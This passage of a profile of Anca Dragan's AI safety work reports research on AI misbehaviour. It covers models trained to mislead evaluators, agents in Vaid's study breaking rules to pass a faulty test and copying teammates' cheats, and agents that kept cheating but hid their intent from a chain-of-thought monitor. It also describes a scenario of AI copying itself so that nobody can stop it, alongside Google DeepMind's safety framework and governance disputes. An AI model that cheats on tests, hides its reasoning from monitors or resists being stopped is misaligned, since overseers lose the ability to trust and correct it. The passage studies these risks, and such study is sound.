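| Answers, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Dragan told her audience that performance got worse, a stronger claim than the paper's overall finding. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become lazy. When the team rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

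The experiment supports Dragan's claim that mistaken feedback teaches a model to please its judges, but it does not show that the models knew they were misleading anyone. Wen and colleagues also used a probe to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. Similar probes had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than chance. Either the models had no internal record of being wrong, or the probe missed it. The models were small even for 2024 and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

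Evidence also came from stronger models outside such experiments. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that current systems showed deception, reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded) and sycophancy so bad that one developer had to withdraw a model. He also noted that reasoning models and coding agents had gone from niche to ubiquitous in under a year. Dragan's reassurance that models could not yet do much of consequence was therefore weaker a year after she gave it.

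In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Its instructions were not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

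These agents could see the rule but broke it to pass a test. That fits Dragan's claim that a model can know what people want and do something else, but it differs from the deception she fears. In their written reasoning, agents often justified copying the cheat by citing its earlier acceptance, as if they had permission. Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. Vaid warned that written reasoning can leave out the real causes of behaviour. Still, an agent that thinks it has permission is closer to Dragan's mistaken model, which people can correct, than to her scheming one. Correction only partly worked here, since 59 of 172 agents copied a cheat even though an AI reviewer had rejected it in nearly every case.

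The experiments also provide little evidence about lasting goals. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so the habit mostly stayed in the conversation. The models were already trained and did not change during the experiments, so these results cannot show what goals they learned in training. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a capable model need not behave this way. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

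Experiments that did change models through training come closer to Dragan's argument about deception. In one that Vaid summarises, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained agents partly on the verdict of a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to cheat. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment can arise even when training penalises only a model's final actions, and that the concealed cheating carried over to tasks the model had not seen. Training can therefore reward hiding, as Dragan argued. But repeated penalties could produce this result without any planning by the model, because they leave undetected cheating in place. In her coding example, the model must work out the escape because its goal requires it, without ever having practised it.

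Shah is more hopeful than the coding example suggests. In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, he told Robert Wiblin that he expected researchers to see problems coming and thought they could already work on the underlying difficulties, such as overseeing systems more capable than people. He allowed that some risk remains when AI systems become powerful enough to take over, because they might not behave as weaker ones do. Wiblin objected that success in aligning today's models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones. Dragan's argument partly supports that objection, because a model that knew people would disapprove might behave well for as long as they were checking.

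## The extreme-risks paper and her work at Google DeepMind

While still at Berkeley, Dragan co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which describes how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe and how companies and governments should prevent it, and includes a list of things AI companies should do. The group posted a first version in October 2023, and *Science* published the final one on 20 May 2024. Dragan is the twentieth of 25 authors. The paper lists her affiliation as UC Berkeley, with a note that she joined Google DeepMind after the manuscript was written. She therefore backed its demands on AI companies before she was responsible for safety at one of them. It is unknown how much of the text she wrote.

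### What the paper asked for

Companies were racing to build general systems that could act on their own. Bengio and colleagues reported that each year, spending on training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates imply that effective computing power was growing roughly tenfold a year, though that figure does not appear in the paper. The researchers thought AI might outperform people across many critical domains within that decade or the next. Only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

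The paper's account of how a system acquires a bad goal, through a flawed reward or an unfamiliar situation, matches Dragan's research. Such a system might then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers so that nobody can stop it. People could also lose control without any plotting by AI. If AI workers are faster and cheaper than human ones, a company or an army that insists on human checks may lose to one that doesn't.

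The authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments and accept independent scrutiny of them. These commitments name the safety measures a company will take if it finds particular dangerous capabilities in its models.

These commitments were meant to apply only until governments had written proper rules. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" recommends that governments protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers already do. For exceptionally capable systems, governments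 would need to be ready to license development and to halt it.

This is a lot to ask on thin evidence. The authors gave no probability that people would lose control of AI. They justified the one-third figure as comparable to spending on capabilities rather than deriving it from the cost of the research, and they admitted that technical work might not solve the problem in time. A sceptic could fairly ask why a government should license software on that basis, especially since large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones can't.

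The paper proposes tying the burden to what AI can do. Strict rules would take effect automatically when systems reached certain capabilities and would relax if progress slowed. Small, predictable models would avoid most of the bureaucracy, and the developer of a weak system could easily show that it was safe. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger is science fiction, because if they are right, the rules would impose little burden. It does not justify the one-third share, which would apply immediately. It also relies on tests for dangerous capabilities, which the authors say can reveal a capability but cannot reliably rule one out. They therefore want large safety margins, which would bring back some of the burden.

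### The framework and the 2025 plan

Google DeepMind published its own if-then commitments, the Frontier Safety Framework, in the same month as the *Science* paper. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without added safeguards. Staff test whether models are approaching a level, and the company then decides how to protect them from theft and misuse.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, described the later versions of the framework. Version 2 set out more clearly which safeguards each level requires and, by their account, made Google DeepMind the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. Version 3 added harmful manipulation. Version 3.1, the latest they mention, added "tracked capability levels" for less severe risks, with lighter obligations. The AGI safety team did much of the early work,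 but by 2026 many teams across Google shared the work, so the framework is not Dragan's own achievement.

The broader plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which the company published in April 2025. It has about thirty authors, including Dragan, and Shah is listed first. It sorts severe risks into four areas. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Misalignment is when an AI system knowingly does harm its developer did not intend. Mistakes are when the system does harm without realising it. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering can handle many mistakes and no single developer can fix structural risks.

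By these definitions, the robot that clears away the house of cards makes a mistake, while a model that acts despite knowing people would object is misaligned. The plan's focus therefore matches the change in Dragan's worries by October 2024, though the plan has too many authors to tell whose idea that focus was.

The plan makes five main assumptions:

- Developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way.
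- AI will not stop improving at the human level.
- Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, and it could be by 2030.
- AI may speed up AI research, and so its own progress.
- Capabilities will grow fairly smoothly in relation to the computing power and effort that go into them.

The last assumption matters most, because it lets researchers test their methods on today's models and correct them as they go. It allows for very fast progress in calendar time if AI multiplies the research effort. But Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to prepare for sudden breakthroughs, and a real jump in capability would leave the plan's methods untested when they were most needed. Shah said in an interview, reproduced in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, that the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead.

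### How the work changed

In the discussion of the August 2024 post that Dragan wrote with Shah and Farquhar, one member of the AGI team saw much less overlap between present and future safety work than she did. By July 2026 the team had moved towards her position. In their 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar wrote that they used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities, partly because these "seemed poor analogies for future risks". They now thought current models were probably similar enough to the systems that would accelerate AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other. In a new area of work, Deep Alignment, the team works with the teams that build Gemini to put its results into the model. Dragan did not write the summary, and Shah and Farquhar explained the change by saying that current models resemble future ones, so her influence on it is a guess.

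The team also changed its approach to interpretability. In 2024 it concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The autoencoders mostly failed on practical tasks, and the team moved most of its effort to other methods. One result of that shift was a set of probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, which are now part of Gemini's defences against misuse.

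Some of the team's research addresses the problem in Dragan's example of the stolen restaurant table. In ordinary reinforcement learning, her thumbs-up at the end also rewards the earlier step of breaking into the booking system. A method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) instead rewards each step only for the overseer's approval of that step, including how useful she expects it to be later. The assistant then gains nothing from a trick that would lead to reward several steps later, even if the overseer would never have noticed it. However, the assistant also has no reason to pursue a good plan whose benefits she can't foresee.

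Helping the overseer directly is difficult. Human raters became much better at checking facts when the team gave them evidence gathered by AI. When the team also showed them the AI's reasoning and confidence, the raters could trust it too much, and their overall accuracy fell.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Dragan has put her name most prominently to the case for keeping a model's chain of thought readable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, presented written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Dragan was one of many authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that he wrote the paper with Balesni and named three advisers, including Shah but not Dragan, so her part was probably small.

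She had a much larger share in "The case for reasoning transparency", a 2026 essay she wrote with only Shah. The essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute, a platform that Google and Google DeepMind researchers started for ideas about AGI. Shah and Dragan describe the chain of thought as a window into a model's reasoning that lets people watch for scheming and deception, and they want developers to keep it open. The institute's pieces do not represent Google's official view, so the essay does not commit the company to anything.

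The main objection is that a model can reach an answer one way and write down different reasoning, just as people make up reasons after the fact. Shah and Farquhar recall that this was the prevailing opinion a couple of years earlier, and that people concluded the written reasoning was useless for safety.

The team agrees that a model's written reasoning is often unfaithful, but says this tends to happen on easy tasks. A model can multiply 6 by 7 without writing anything, so any reasoning it writes beside the answer may not reflect how it got there. It cannot plan a long engineering project without writing down intermediate results and reading them back, much as a person does long division on paper. If a harmful plan takes that much thought, at least some of the plan should be in the text. The team reported experiments that support this, and devised a measure called opaque serial depth, which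 is roughly how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything readable.

The reply is convincing for difficult plans, but it covers less than it first seems to. A model may need to write out its plan without needing to write out its motive. In the restaurant example, the assistant might write every step of changing the booking and never mention that it wanted a thumbs-up. The reply also covers fewer tasks as models improve, because a problem that needs written reasoning today may not need it next year. Finally, it shows only that the text contains the information, not that people can understand it, though at present they usually can because models learned to reason from human language.

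Developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning if they adopt designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words, or train a model until its reasoning merely looks innocent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish tests of how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor and report the results with each model. It treats monitoring as one layer of defence among several. Korbak noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun discussing the subject in the documents they release with their models. Shah and Farquhar call this a "tentative industry consensus" and credit their team with helping to bring it about. But the norm is voluntary, and a company that found a cheaper or more capable design with unreadable reasoning would have a strong reason to drop it.

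### The company's record

The one-third share is the hardest of the *Science* paper's demands to check. Shah and Farquhar give no spending figures. The AGI team had between 30 and 50 people in 2024, in a laboratory of thousands. Other teams also work on safety, but the total would reach a third only if safety work were counted generously.

Google DeepMind has done better on if-then commitments, which it has published and revised several times. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, said that if a model reached a critical capability level without suitable safeguards, "we would not be launching". Citing Google's own evaluations, she said this had not happened. The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to set the thresholds and have independent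 experts check the developer's case.

A dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much depends on how Google interprets its own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers pledged to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, published a short safety document about three weeks later, and added more detail at the end of April. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its commitments. The activist group PauseAI published the letter.

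Google had explained that the March release was experimental and that full documentation would come with general availability. That explanation is weak, since the public could already use the model and an experimental label does not make it less capable. Google also said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. This reply is more substantial, but the complaint was about telling the public the results of testing. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, the company published a separate report applying the Frontier Safety Framework, which is closer to what the critics wanted.

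Outside ratings have also improved. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Google DeepMind a D+ in December 2024, a C− in July 2025 and a C in December 2025. Both 2025 assessments ranked it below Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they are a better measure of openness than of model safety.

### The changes of August 2026

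On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Neither Pichai's memo nor Hassabis's mentions Dragan or the safety teams.

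The change may still affect her organisation. Hassabis was one of the two people she thought had wanted her for the job, and he no longer runs the laboratory day to day. His successor is responsible for Gemini's development at a time of commercial pressure. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target. In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three anonymous engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence from the rest of Google.

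Later that month, news broke that Google was moving a second group, the AI responsibility team, out of the laboratory altogether and into global affairs, which also runs lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September and puts the team at roughly 90 people. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises the original report by Erin Woo in the Wall Street Journal. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying, and managers refused. Google said that bringing its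 responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

Google had argued the opposite two years earlier. In *Building for our AI future*, published in April 2024, it announced that it was moving responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If that closeness helped, being further away now probably makes the team's work harder, unless the team keeps its access in practice.

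Google almost certainly did not move Dragan's organisation, although the word "safety" in DIGITIMES's headline could suggest that it did. When she took the job, she spoke of the responsibility staff as people she would work with, not as part of her own group. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a job advertisement of 14 August, places the AGI team inside the laboratory, though it predates the September move. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous digest and weak evidence on its own, reports that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay, and that the departing team would keep its access to computing resources. The move may still affect her organisation, because the Frontier Safety Framework depends on risk tests, including the kind the departing team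 runs.

Dragan probably still leads AI Safety and Alignment. Her FAR.AI profile, *Anca Dragan*, gives her title as director, alongside her Berkeley professorship, but it is undated, and no public source confirms her role after the September move.

### Influence from the inside

Unlike outsiders, safety researchers inside a laboratory can study models before release and change what the company ships. Gemini's probes, for example, required changes in many parts of Google's systems. Shah and Farquhar say the framework helped by making the company start on such defences well before it needed them. Shah also has influence outside the company. Wiblin introduced him in an 80,000 Hours interview as one of the more influential people to come out of the alignment field. Most of the evidence for this influence comes from the people who claim it, but the probes are in use and other developers have taken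 up the question of readable reasoning.

The opposing case is that these researchers make the company look responsible without being able to stop it. Alex Turner, a former research scientist there, describes such a case in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Early in 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept military contracts without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. Senior managers insisted that Google would not sign such a deal. Google signed one in the spring, with restrictions that Turner judged even weaker than OpenAI's, and Turner resigned.

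Turner concedes that readers cannot verify the descriptions of private conversations. The dispute was also about a customer rather than a model's safety, and Dragan's organisation may have more say on technical questions. But the responsibility team worked on such questions, and its objections did not stop the move to global affairs. Turner had thought that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left, but might listen to about ten who were hard to replace. If that is right, safety staff have leverage only when they are hard to replace and willing to leave.

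The *Science* paper further supports the sceptics. Dragan and her co-authors expected competition to push companies into cutting corners unless governments stopped them, and goodwill inside a laboratory does not remove that pressure. The successes that Shah and Farquhar list do not settle the matter either, because probes and better training make it easier to release a model that Google wants to release anyway. Keeping King's promise not to launch would be a harder test, but by her account no model had yet required the company to do so.
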